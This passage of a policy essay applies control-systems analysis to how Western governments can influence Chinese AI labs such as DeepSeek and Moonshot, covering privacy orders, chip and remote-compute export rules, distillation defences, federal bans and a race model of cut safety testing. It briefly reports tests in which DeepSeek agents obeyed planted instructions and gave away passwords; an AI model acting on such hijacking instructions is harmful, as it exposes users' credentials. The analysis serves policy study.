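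Within two days, the Garante had gone from questioning the lab to ordering a block. In practice, the protection came from the app being unavailable, which meant that fewer Italians sent data abroad. An analyst working from the legal text might still draw an arrow from the Garante down to DeepSeek, because the order was formally a command to the foreign company. But the Garante had learned nothing about the data DeepSeek already held, and its order could not affect anyone who ran the downloaded weights. Leveson's list of accident causes includes cases like this one, in which a controller gives an appropriate command and the process does not follow it.

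Other regulators did better with the same company. South Korea's privacy commission had new downloads of the app suspended on 15 February 2025. DeepSeek appointed a representative in the country and admitted that it had partly neglected Korean privacy law. The commission found that the company had sent users' prompts to a cloud firm affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped those transfers in April and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean stores on 28 April.

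Even in Italy, DeepSeek did not keep denying jurisdiction. The competition authority, a separate body, opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek gave users too little warning that its chatbot can make things up. It closed the case in January 2026 after the company made binding commitments to improve the warnings.

DeepSeek will sometimes obey a foreign regulator. In both cases the demand was easy to meet and concerned the hosted app, which the company can edit at any time. Neither regulator asked it to delay a model or withhold weights. The two successes don't explain why Korea got an answer in weeks when the Garante got a refusal, but they suggest drawing DeepSeek's app and its model development as separate boxes, because a foreign regulator can have weak control over the app and none over the training.

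### Chips and rented computers

A government can influence a foreign lab's training more easily through what the lab buys. The most capable AI chips are American designs, mostly Nvidia's, and Washington has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites an official US estimate that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Chinese labs' dependence on American chips gives the United States a means of influencing them that no data protection authority has.

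American officials have not used it consistently. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Beijing then approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the committee cites reports that more than 400,000 of the chips could reach leading Chinese companies. Either government could therefore have blocked the sales.

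Chinese labs had meanwhile found another source of computing power. Rules about where a chip is shipped do not stop a company from renting one abroad. ByteDance was reportedly using about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a local cloud company, and Alibaba was reportedly training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asia. Leveson discusses accidents in which one part of a system changes and the controls around it do not. The Ariane 5 rocket, for example, flew a new trajectory with guidance software written for its predecessor, and was lost shortly after launch. American controls likewise assumed that computing power stays where the chips are, which was no longer true once cloud services had grown.

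BIS tried to catch up twice in 2026. In May, guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence for advanced chips meant for companies headquartered in China, even when those companies are operating elsewhere. It did not require genuine data centre operators to shut down existing services. A stricter rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed this rule, so an analyst diagramming the control action should not show BIS as its only source.

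The November rule controls who uses the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to customers headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in such a country. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on any of these customers after the original export. A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

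The rule defines "significant" by a limit of 12 million in *total processing performance*. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800, and the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. ByteDance's reported Malaysian cluster is about a hundred times the limit.

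A lab could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3 without triggering the rule. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.79 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That would take about five months on 750 such chips. But Chinese labs now want to build much larger models.

Observation is the weak point because the supplier has to know who the customer's ultimate parent is, and Chinese companies have hidden this before. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, made nearly three million chip components for a Chinese design firm that passed them on to Huawei, which had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. The diversion became known in October 2024, when researchers found one of the components inside a Huawei processor. Under the new rule, a cloud company in Johor or Jakarta has to detect the kind of concealment that TSMC missed.

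The reported effects are large, though the rule is only weeks old. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites people familiar with Moonshot's plans who said the company expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to twelve or more if it loses its overseas computing power. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reports that Moonshot trains mostly on rented chips and prefers foreign suppliers. The company had already cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

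These are forecasts from unnamed sources, and a company that hopes for licences or help from Beijing may have reason to overstate the damage. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so much of the rented capacity may still be running. The price of renting one of Nvidia's newest chips fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, which is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand but could have other causes. The release date of Kimi K4 will be the first solid evidence.

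Moonshot is also adapting by renting more capacity in Europe, and it plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. If that works, the rule will have reduced American influence over the lab, because Washington can restrict only what the lab still needs from the United States.

### Copying from American models

American labs also control an input, access to their own models. To distill one of these models, a rival has to open accounts with the lab that runs it and send large numbers of questions. These arrive on the lab's servers, where staff can look for patterns such as thousands of accounts working through the same kind of task.

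American officials and companies say that Chinese labs have distilled American models for years. In September 2026 a joint US statement accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and others of doing so "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). That month Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it suspected were distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. In February it had attributed about 16 million to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The two counts cover different companies, and better detection would raise the figure even if distillation had not increased.

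Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation, and credited original changes to the model's architecture. The House Select Committee on the CCP uses the word "steal" for distillation and other conduct, but concedes that existing law does not always clearly cover such conduct.

The labs can close an account without winning the legal argument. They can also block customers from China, demand proof of identity and return only a summary of the model's reasoning, which makes the answers less useful as training material. One of Reuters' sources blamed such safeguards for part of the delay to Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters due in November 2026. This effect is better established than the one on Moonshot's schedule, because the planned date has passed without a release, but only one anonymous source links the delay to the safeguards.

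Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot began to distill models from Google and Meta as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Any one of the four companies can undo the block on distillation by being less careful, so this control is weaker than the success of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests. The diagram should therefore show each American lab as a controller of its own service, with an arrow from Washington only if the government orders or coordinates the defences.

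### The Entity List

The US government does not use some of the powers it has over foreign developers. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which American suppliers may not sell controlled goods without a licence, and licences are hard to get. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations. In June 2026 the administration was still holding off because it did not want to increase tensions with Beijing. That account may be out of date, because *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (杨, 2026) reports that China was publicly objecting to US restrictions on the company by October.

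A listing would restrict what DeepSeek can buy from American suppliers. It would not forbid Americans to use DeepSeek's app or download its models, so it would not address data sent abroad or insecure agents in the United States.

Wahlström and Rollenhagen observe that safety is never the only preference in a control loop, and that designers should decide in advance how the others rank against it. The stalled listing shows why this matters, because Washington's goal for DeepSeek competes with its goals for trade with China, and the ranking can change before a summit. Beijing can also discourage action by threatening to retaliate. When the November rule on rented computing became public, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). An analyst who marks the Entity List as an available control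 action should therefore note who can veto its use and what might change their mind.

### Whether a slower lab is a safer one

The levers with the strongest reported effect on Chinese labs affect how fast those labs advance. Whether that prevents a loss depends on which loss the analyst has in mind.

The best argument for delay is that it gives defenders more time to prepare for attacks. If Moonshot releases Kimi K4 a year after K3 instead of six months, hospitals and software companies get six more months to fix the flaws that it could exploit, provided that they use the time and that no other lab publishes an equally capable model first. The second condition is hard to meet because Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also publish weights, and American and European companies are free to do so.

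Delay does much less about a model that is unsafe for reasons other than its ability. The R1-0528 agents that obeyed planted instructions in CAISI's tests would have given away the same passwords if DeepSeek had released the model six months later. BIS says the November rule aims to keep Chinese companies from getting around chip restrictions. Its announcement does not mention how those companies test their models. In principle, a licence could include a testing condition, such as requiring the customer to let CAISI test a model before publishing the weights. This would give the US some influence over the safety of models as well as the speed of their development, although Beijing and the lab would both have to accept the condition.

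Scarcity could also make a lab less careful. Safety tests use computing power and staff time, and managers short of both may cut testing before training. There is no direct evidence that Chinese labs have done this. They already published few safety results before the November rule, so the rule cannot be the original cause of that. A lab with more time between releases might equally use it for testing. Nothing reported about Moonshot or Z.ai indicates which they would do.

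A restriction on large models can also push a lab toward smaller, more efficient ones. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, the delay led to a model that needs less hardware and that more people, including attackers, can run beyond anyone's control.

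None of the foreign levers therefore lets a Western government meet all four conditions for overseeing how DeepSeek develops its models, though Beijing comes closer to meeting them. DeepSeek told the Garante that European law did not apply to it. But *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that, according to Chinese state media, the company has registered under China's proposed export rules in order to release its models abroad.

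| Lever | Conditions met for a Chinese lab | Delay | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act duties | Goal, and on paper the power to act; little feedback from open models below the systemic-risk threshold | Enforceable since August 2026 | No Chinese developer among the first signatories of the code |
| California and New York laws | Goal; power to act and feedback only above high thresholds | 15 days or 72 hours for an incident report | V3 used about a thirtieth of California's compute threshold |
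| Korean privacy order | All four, for the hosted app only | 72 days until the app returned | DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to a ByteDance affiliate |
| Italian data protection order | Goal; action only on exposure at home | Two days from question to order | DeepSeek denied that EU law applied |
| US pre-release testing | Goal; observation if the lab volunteers or opens a service early | Up to 30 days before release | CAISI tested Kimi K3 without authority over Moonshot |
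| Controls on chip sales | A goal about capability; action on inputs; partial observation | Months to years, because labs keep the chips they have | Labs rented chips abroad; the policy on H200s loosened in 2026 |
| Rule on rented computing | A goal about capability; action on inputs; observation depends on data centres knowing their customers | 90 days for existing services, then at least one model generation | Moonshot expects 12 months or more between releases if it is cut off |
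| US labs' defences against distillation | All four over their own services; none over the foreign lab | Short once staff spot an account | GLM-5.5 is late, partly for this reason by one account; Moonshot moved to other models |
| Entity List | Legal power to act; the goal competes with trade policy | Approved in 2025, still on hold in June 2026 | None while the listing was on hold |

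## Placing foreign labs outside the boundary as a disturbance

A government that cannot command DeepSeek can still prepare for whatever DeepSeek releases. To model that preparation, an analyst treats the lab as a disturbance outside the system boundary and includes only domestic controllers, such as ministries, cloud providers and hospitals.

In control engineering terms, the weather is the main disturbance for a heating system that has to keep the rooms of a house at 20 degrees. The system cannot change the weather and can only make up for the heat that the house loses.

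STAMP requires analysts to assume the worst conditions outside the boundary, so a broken boiler is a hazard in October even if the winter turns out mild. A hospital with an unrepaired software flaw is likewise in a hazardous state even if no published model can exploit the flaw yet.

To apply the rule to foreign labs, the analyst writes down a worst case, for example that any lab may publish, without notice or safety tests, the weights of a model as capable as the best US model on the market. This is harsher than the situation in December 2026, when the best open models trail by some months, but defences have to last, since a hospital may keep the same computers for ten years. The worst case also needs a limit, because if the assumed model can break into anything, every defence fails and the exercise cannot help anyone choose between defences.

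### Three ways to withstand a disturbance

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and turns up the boiler when the room gets cold. This is feedback correction. The thermostat responds the same way to an open window and a snowstorm, so nobody needs to know the cause. The policy equivalent is incident response. A hospital notices an intruder, disconnects the affected machines, restores its files from backups and tells the national cyber agency, which warns other hospitals. These steps are the same whichever lab's model the intruder used. The weakness is that feedback correction begins only after something has gone wrong. If the first sign of trouble is an outbreak of an engineered virus, people are already dying when the response begins.

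Some heating systems also have a sensor outside the house, so that the boiler can start before the rooms cool down. Engineers call this *feedforward*. Governments do something similar when they test foreign models on release, as CAISI and the UK's AISI did with Kimi K3. An outdoor reading is only useful if the controller is set up with how much heat a given drop in temperature requires, and the equivalent relationship is hard to work out for AI. A hospital can't predict from Kimi K3's score on ExploitBench how many attacks to expect. Tests can also be incomplete. For example, CAISI did not test DeepSeek V4 Pro for hijacking.

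The third answer is a safety margin. Thick insulation and an oversized boiler help in any cold spell, including one that no sensor predicted. In policy, shielding acts as the insulation by keeping a foreign model away from sensitive data and systems. Resilience acts as the oversized boiler. A hospital with offline backups and staff who can work on paper for a week will cope with many kinds of attack. But a margin costs money every day, whether or not it is needed, and a finance ministry may see little reason to keep paying after several quiet years.

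### When the disturbance reacts

A simple formula shows what the first of these answers can achieve. Let *d* be the harm that foreign models would do in a year if nobody responded, and *y* the harm that remains after the response. The strength of the response is *K*, meaning that for each unit of harm that remains, the government prevents *K* units. Then

y = d − Ky, which gives y = d/(1 + K).

With a disturbance of 100 and a response strength of 4, the remaining harm is 20, and the government has prevented the other 80. All the numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real lab.

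Doubling the response to 8 would leave 11. Shielding reduces *d* instead. If it keeps half of the harm from reaching the country, a response of strength 4 leaves 10. The formula gives the level at which harm settles and ignores delay. A strong response based on old information can miss its target, as when a regulator bans a model that most users have already replaced with a newer one.

The weather doesn't get colder because someone turned up the boiler, but a lab or its users may react to a countermeasure. Let *g* be the fraction of the prevented harm that comes back because of this reaction. If a ministry blocks DeepSeek's app for ten officials and five of them paste the same documents into the app on their own phones, *g* is 0.5. The response *Ky* now adds *gKy* to the disturbance, so

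y = d + gKy − Ky, which gives y = d/(1 + K(1 − g)).

| Response strength *K* | Harm left if nobody reacts (*g* = 0) | Harm left if half comes back (*g* = 0.5) | Harm left if all comes back (*g* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 33 | 100 |
| 8 | 11 | 20 | 100 |
| 16 | 6 | 11 | 100 |

With *g* at 0.5, the government has to respond twice as strongly to bring the harm back to 20. With *g* at 1, the harm is 100 however strongly the government responds, the same as if it had done nothing. At a strength of 4, the government would prevent 400 units of harm a year, and all 400 would return.

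The fraction *g* can also lie outside the range in the table. If it is above 1, the countermeasure makes things worse than no response would, and if it is below 0, the lab's reaction helps. For example, if the lab reacts to a ban by fixing the fault that prompted it, *g* might be −0.5, and a response of strength 4 would leave only 14. An analyst who treats a foreign lab as a disturbance like the weather assumes that *g* is zero.

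### Bans on official use

Most of the governments that acted against DeepSeek in 2025 chose shielding, and they started with their own computers. Taiwan told its agencies not to use DeepSeek on 31 January, eleven days after R1's release. Four days later, Australia ordered its agencies to remove it. In February, South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked access on their computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

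American states moved about as fast. Virginia's governor banned DeepSeek from state devices and networks on 11 February. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*, the governor cited the Chinese government's possible access to data, as well as studies that found unencrypted transmissions and weak resistance to jailbreaks. Texas and New York also took executive action, while lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills covering DeepSeek and other Chinese models. One state order, described in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), applies to employees on state devices, contractors on equipment that the state owns or leases, and anyone who connects through the state's wireless networks.

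Czechia followed in July 2025, after a warning from its cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB. The agency judged that DeepSeek "almost certainly" collects and stores chat histories and device details, and that its founder had probably taken part in research with military uses. *Defending Against DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from FDD, a national security institute in Washington, reports these findings.

The US federal government took longer to act as a whole. The Navy, NASA and some other agencies restricted DeepSeek early, and a December 2025 law covered national security systems in the intelligence agencies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not order all civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek until 24 July 2026, eighteen months after R1. The public learned of the order on 19 October, when DHS released a notice for the next day's Federal Register, the government's official journal. Bot Mutiny's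 *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the notice at length.

The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under it, a council of federal officials uses public and secret information to examine suppliers that may endanger national security, and recommends whether to exclude them. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that DHS can then act on the recommendation by issuing orders for civilian agencies, as can the Defense Department for defence agencies and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies.

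Congress wrote the act with more than China in mind. The intelligence office used it against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. The power suits a disturbance model well because it lets officials act on a supplier's products in the United States without any authority over the supplier.

The DHS order requires agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove the ones they have. Agencies must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not apply to national security systems or those that hold the most closely guarded intelligence.

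An agency can request an exception for a compelling reason, such as a critical task it could not otherwise carry out. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides on these requests. Until the removal is complete, DHS encourages agencies to monitor their traffic and log possible leaks.

DHS's reasons mostly concern the hosted service. DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the security services wide access to them, and the company collects personal information when someone opens an account. DHS fears that prompts from officials or vendors could give China usable intelligence. It also cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

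None of this would apply to an agency that ran the open weights on its own computers. For that case DHS gives a weaker reason, that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". CAISI's hijacking tests would better support a ban on local copies, at least for the 2025 models.

In a control structure, DHS is the controller and the agencies' purchasing and computer systems are the controlled process. DeepSeek doesn't need a box in the diagram, because every instruction in the order goes to someone in the United States and an agency can comply without DeepSeek's knowledge.

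Feedback is the difficult part. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that DeepSeek is hard to track inside other companies' products.

The wording also leaves hard cases. DeepSeek has published versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it trained on R1's outputs. The agency has to decide whether a product that runs on the Llama version, an American model with further training by DeepSeek, was "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

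Contractors do some of this work. A federal contracting clause forbids them to supply or use an excluded product in performing a contract, and PilieroMazza notes that they must check the government's contracting website, SAM.gov, for orders while the contract runs. Agencies had 60 days after the order was issued to request exceptions. Bot Mutiny observes that the notice does not settle how to count the 60 days, but if they began on 24 July, the deadline passed on 22 September, almost four weeks before the notice became public. In that case, a supplier whose product needed an exception might not have known to ask its agency for help.

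The exceptions could also become a bottleneck. In 2025, FDD raised this concern about the No Adversarial AI Act, a bill in Congress that would ban federal use of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea but allow similar waivers. Under an earlier ban on Chinese-made drones, officials at several agencies reported delays to research and operations while they waited for permission. FDD also warned that the government had lost many of the AI specialists who would have to judge the requests. If a margin burdens agencies too much, they will be tempted to work around it, which would add to *g*.

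### What the bans leave untouched

A ban on official use protects government data and systems. It does not restrict private companies or individuals, so a criminal can still use DeepSeek's weights to attack a hospital, and someone who wants help with a virus can still download them. Domestic labs that feel pressure from DeepSeek's prices will still feel it after the ban, reduced only by whatever government business they win.

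The US order also names only one lab, DeepSeek. An agency could replace DeepSeek with Kimi K3 or Qwen without breaking this order, although both come from companies under the same Chinese laws. DHS describes the disturbance as a lab whose home state can demand its data, and that description covers many more labs than the order does. The bills in Georgia, Kansas and Congress come closer to covering them all.

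Private-sector use of Chinese models is large. Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, cites CNBC figures from OpenRouter, a platform where developers can choose among many companies' models. Every week since 8 February 2026, Chinese models have processed more than 30% of the tokens that US companies used there, and in some weeks up to 46%. Developers who compare prices there probably choose cheap models more often than other companies do, so the share in the whole economy is likely to be lower. Even so, private-sector use far exceeds what a ban on federal purchases can directly reach.

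The ban may indirectly affect these companies. Experts in The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect it to influence how software firms, cloud providers and other businesses choose models. The likely reason is that a company selling the same software to a federal agency and a bank would have to maintain two versions to keep DeepSeek in the bank's, and removing it from both may be cheaper. A company with no federal customers doesn't have this reason to drop DeepSeek, though its lawyers may wonder whether a wider ban is coming.

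Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecommunications analyst whom Zhang interviewed for the state newspaper Global Times, sees this deterrence as deliberate. Ma says Washington is using procurement bans, limits on defence suppliers and congressional investigations to raise the cost and political risk of using Chinese models. Ma also expects the ban to have little effect on their adoption worldwide, because anyone can run the published weights. Both predictions could hold, since American suppliers with government contracts could drop DeepSeek while developers in Brazil or Indonesia keep using it. OpenRouter's figures for the months after October will be an early test of whether the ban deters American users.

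### China's reply

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, objected on the day the notice appeared in the Federal Register, saying that China opposes stretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026).

The commerce ministry went further, accusing Washington of ignoring the consensus reached by the two countries' leaders. It said that China would take "all necessary measures" against actions that cause substantive harm to its interests. That condition left Beijing free to do nothing, since a ban on official use does DeepSeek little harm. Chan reports that Beijing had proposed restrictions on exports of some advanced AI models the week before. That proposal cannot have been a reply to the published notice, but it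 could have been a reply to the order, which was by then almost three months old.

A disturbance model of the ban leaves out China's reply because the Chinese government, the only component that could have produced it, is outside the boundary along with the lab.

### What the placement gets right

A government can shield itself without anyone else's cooperation. Taiwan could protect its ministries within two weeks because it did not have to persuade DeepSeek or Beijing to do anything. During the same two weeks, Italy's data protection authority needed DeepSeek's cooperation and did not get it.

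Placing foreign labs outside the boundary also prevents a false sense of security. With DeepSeek outside, the diagram has no arrow from the Italian authority to the company, so a minister reading it has to consider what happens when the lab acts as it chooses. Australia might have prepared better for the breach of its Medicare portal with such a model, because it would not have counted on a warning from OpenAI or the US government.

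A worst case can also cover labs that nobody has heard of. Few Western officials had plans for DeepSeek in 2024, and a diagram with a box for each important foreign lab would probably have left it out. A hospital that had prepared for capable open weights from any source would not have needed to know about DeepSeek in advance.

### Whether foreign labs react

The first weakness is the assumption that *g* is zero. For bans on official use, the record fits that assumption fairly well. At least half a dozen governments had banned or restricted official use of DeepSeek by the summer of 2025, but the company kept publishing open models, including V4 Pro in 2026. It released an update, V4.1-Flash, a few days before the American notice came out. No public evidence connects the timing or content of these releases with the bans. DeepSeek had little to lose from them, because most people use its models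 for free and Western ministries were never an important market.

It is less clear how the officials reacted. Nobody has published a count of how many switched to their private phones. Any who did would put the same data at risk without any decision by the lab.

The assumption that foreign labs won't respond to a measure fails when the measure burdens them. Chinese labs rented computing power abroad after Washington restricted chip sales, and Moonshot turned to other American models when OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its distillation. A defender of the disturbance placement can fairly object that these measures were attempts to change what the labs do rather than to shield against it, and that an analyst who makes such attempts has already stopped treating the labs as a disturbance.

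But shielding can also give foreign labs a reason to react. If the United States banned private companies from using Chinese models, the labs would stand to lose a large group of users and would have a strong reason to keep them. They could offer models through intermediaries in other countries, cut prices, or let American firms retrain the weights and sell them under new names. The value of *g* therefore depends partly on the size of the measure. Even if the labs did not react to the ban on federal use, they might react to a national one.

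In South Korea, by contrast, DeepSeek changed how it handled users' data after the privacy commission had new downloads of its app suspended. In the formula, *g* was negative because the lab's reaction removed some of the harm that had prompted the suspension. An analyst who treats DeepSeek as a disturbance that does not respond to regulation would not have thought to ask for those changes, and might have kept the app out of the stores permanently.

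### Planning for the worst reaction

Defenders of the placement have a good answer to the problem of reaction, which is to include it in the worst case. Engineers who design for robustness sometimes treat the disturbance as an opponent that picks the most damaging move within a given limit. An analyst can likewise plan for the largest plausible *g*. If that is 0.5, the government should either expect 33 units of harm instead of 20 or double its response to keep harm at 20.

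For some losses the analyst doesn't need to estimate *g*. A hospital can plan as if attackers already have the weights of a model that can exploit every known flaw in the hospital's software. For known flaws, nothing a lab does in reaction to home policy could then give the attackers more than the plan already allows for. Whatever Moonshot decides, the hospital has to repair known flaws quickly, separate its critical machines from the rest and keep backups offline.

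The answer works less well when the limit depends on the lab. To show that *g* is at most 0.5, the analyst has to study who uses the lab's models, what its managers would lose from a ban and which other channels they have. That amounts to building a process model of the lab, which the analyst had hoped to avoid. If the study shows that *g* could be close to 1, the last column of the table applies, and no amount of domestic response will help.

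Planning for the worst reaction also makes some useful measures look pointless. If the Korean commission had assumed that a company would always respond in the most harmful way, it would have had no reason to negotiate with that company.

### No place for an agreement

The second weakness, which would remain even if no lab ever reacted, is that the disturbance diagram leaves out the option of reducing the disturbance by agreement. In the formula, *d* is a given number, and the government can choose only *K* and the amount of shielding. If an agreement between governments cut the disturbance from 100 to 50, for instance because labs on both sides tested models before publishing them, a response of strength 4 would leave 10. To get the same result without the agreement or more shielding, the government would have to raise its response from 4 to 9.

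This matters most for losses that defences at home handle badly, such as deaths from an engineered virus. The people who could act before an open model is published are in the lab or its home state. A worst-case analysis can show that the remaining harm is unacceptable, but it can't produce any further recommendations, because everyone who could lower *d* is outside the boundary.

The model can also hide a drawback of shielding. In October 2026, Washington and Beijing were discussing AI despite their disputes over it. The United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of incidents that affect national security, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen in mid-November, with AI expected on the agenda. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, mentions researchers who want the two governments to look past their differences and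 cooperate. The commerce ministry's complaint about the leaders' consensus suggests the ban could have made cooperation harder. Officials needed to consider that possibility even if the ban ultimately made no difference, and a diagram that ends at the border would not have prompted them to.

Treating foreign labs as a disturbance can be defended on the grounds that no single model has to cover everything. Engineers who design a sea wall take the sea level as given, while other officials negotiate over emissions. This reasoning works for a hospital or a procurement office, which has no say in foreign policy and can leave Beijing out of its model. It is less convincing for a national government, which is responsible for both domestic protections and foreign negotiations. If its only model of AI oversight treats DeepSeek as a disturbance, its officials will keep looking for improvements among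 domestic rules. At the least, the analyst should note beside the disturbance who could reduce it and which department is supposed to be talking to them.

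## Placing foreign labs in the model as competitors

An American lab could still cut its tests to keep up with DeepSeek even if DeepSeek is banned from government computers. To study that race pressure, an analyst includes the foreign lab within the system boundary as a competitor to the domestic labs.

### How the diagram changes

The regulator still sits above OpenAI in the diagram. DeepSeek's box is level with OpenAI's, but no control arrow runs to it from the regulator. Two horizontal arrows carry news, prices and published weights out of DeepSeek's box, so they belong with the flows that are neither control nor feedback.

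One arrow ends at OpenAI, where a strong DeepSeek release can change the managers' process model, for instance by convincing them that their lead is two months rather than eight. It can also change their goals, as when a release date they had treated as flexible becomes a deadline.

The other arrow points to the regulator. Officials who see a strong Chinese model may conclude that domestic models are further behind schedule than they thought, or they may adopt a new goal that competes with safety, such as keeping the national lead. Competition therefore also affects the regulator, which is supposed to hold OpenAI to its tests when competition gets fierce.

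An arrow also runs back from OpenAI to DeepSeek. When OpenAI releases a better model, DeepSeek's managers have a new target and its engineers have a new model to distill. So DeepSeek publishes a strong model, OpenAI moves up its next release and cuts back testing, the regulator allows it, and DeepSeek hurries to catch up again.

How far this goes depends on how strongly each lab reacts. Suppose OpenAI cuts *a* weeks of testing for every week that DeepSeek cuts, and DeepSeek cuts *b* weeks for every week that OpenAI cuts. An initial cut of *x* weeks at OpenAI then grows to

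x/(1 − ab).

Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, but if both are 0.5, a two-week cut grows to 2.7 weeks. If both are 0.9, it grows to 10.5 weeks, and if their product reaches 1, the cuts continue until no testing is left. If DeepSeek doesn't respond to OpenAI, *b* is zero and the pressure runs only from DeepSeek to OpenAI.

With this diagram, STPA identifies a hazard that the disturbance model would miss. The regulator might approve a release too early because it overestimates the rival. An official who relied on DeepSeek's own figure for V4 Pro's lag instead of CAISI's would see much more reason to hurry. One sensible requirement is that the regulator must not relax a rule because of a lead estimate it hasn't checked.

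### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what rational competitors would do under such pressure. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

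A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and that all the teams have chosen the same *s*. One team considers trimming its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. The benefit is therefore εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop trimming when the two are equal, which gives

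s = μ/(ne),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

When μ = 1, the largest possible difference in capability counts for as much as the difference between total safety and none. Two teams at full enmity then choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster, while three choose 0.33 and run a 67% risk. Two teams at half enmity choose total safety and run no risk.

Larger changes in safety don't raise a team's expected payoff either. If one of the two full enemies lowered its safety from 0.5 to 0.4, it would win 59.5% of the time instead of 50%, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.238. Raising its safety to 0.6 would lower the payoff to 0.243. If both teams moved to total safety, each would expect 0.5, twice what it gets by racing, but neither team can bring that about alone.

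The model describes a single race with one finish, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. But OpenAI and DeepSeek release new AI systems every few months, and either could cause harm. The percentages are therefore useful for showing whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but they are not estimates for any real lab.

### Why information can raise the risk

Now suppose that every team knows every team's capability. The most capable team always wins in this version, but it can afford only as much safety as its head start allows. If Δ is its lead over the runner-up, it chooses

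s = Δ/e,

again with a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.1, the leader takes almost no precautions, because with any more the runner-up could drop its own and win. With two teams and μ = 1, the average lead is a third, so the average risk is 67%.

Armstrong and colleagues also give a formula for teams that know only their own capability. With μ = 1, the three cases give these risks of disaster:

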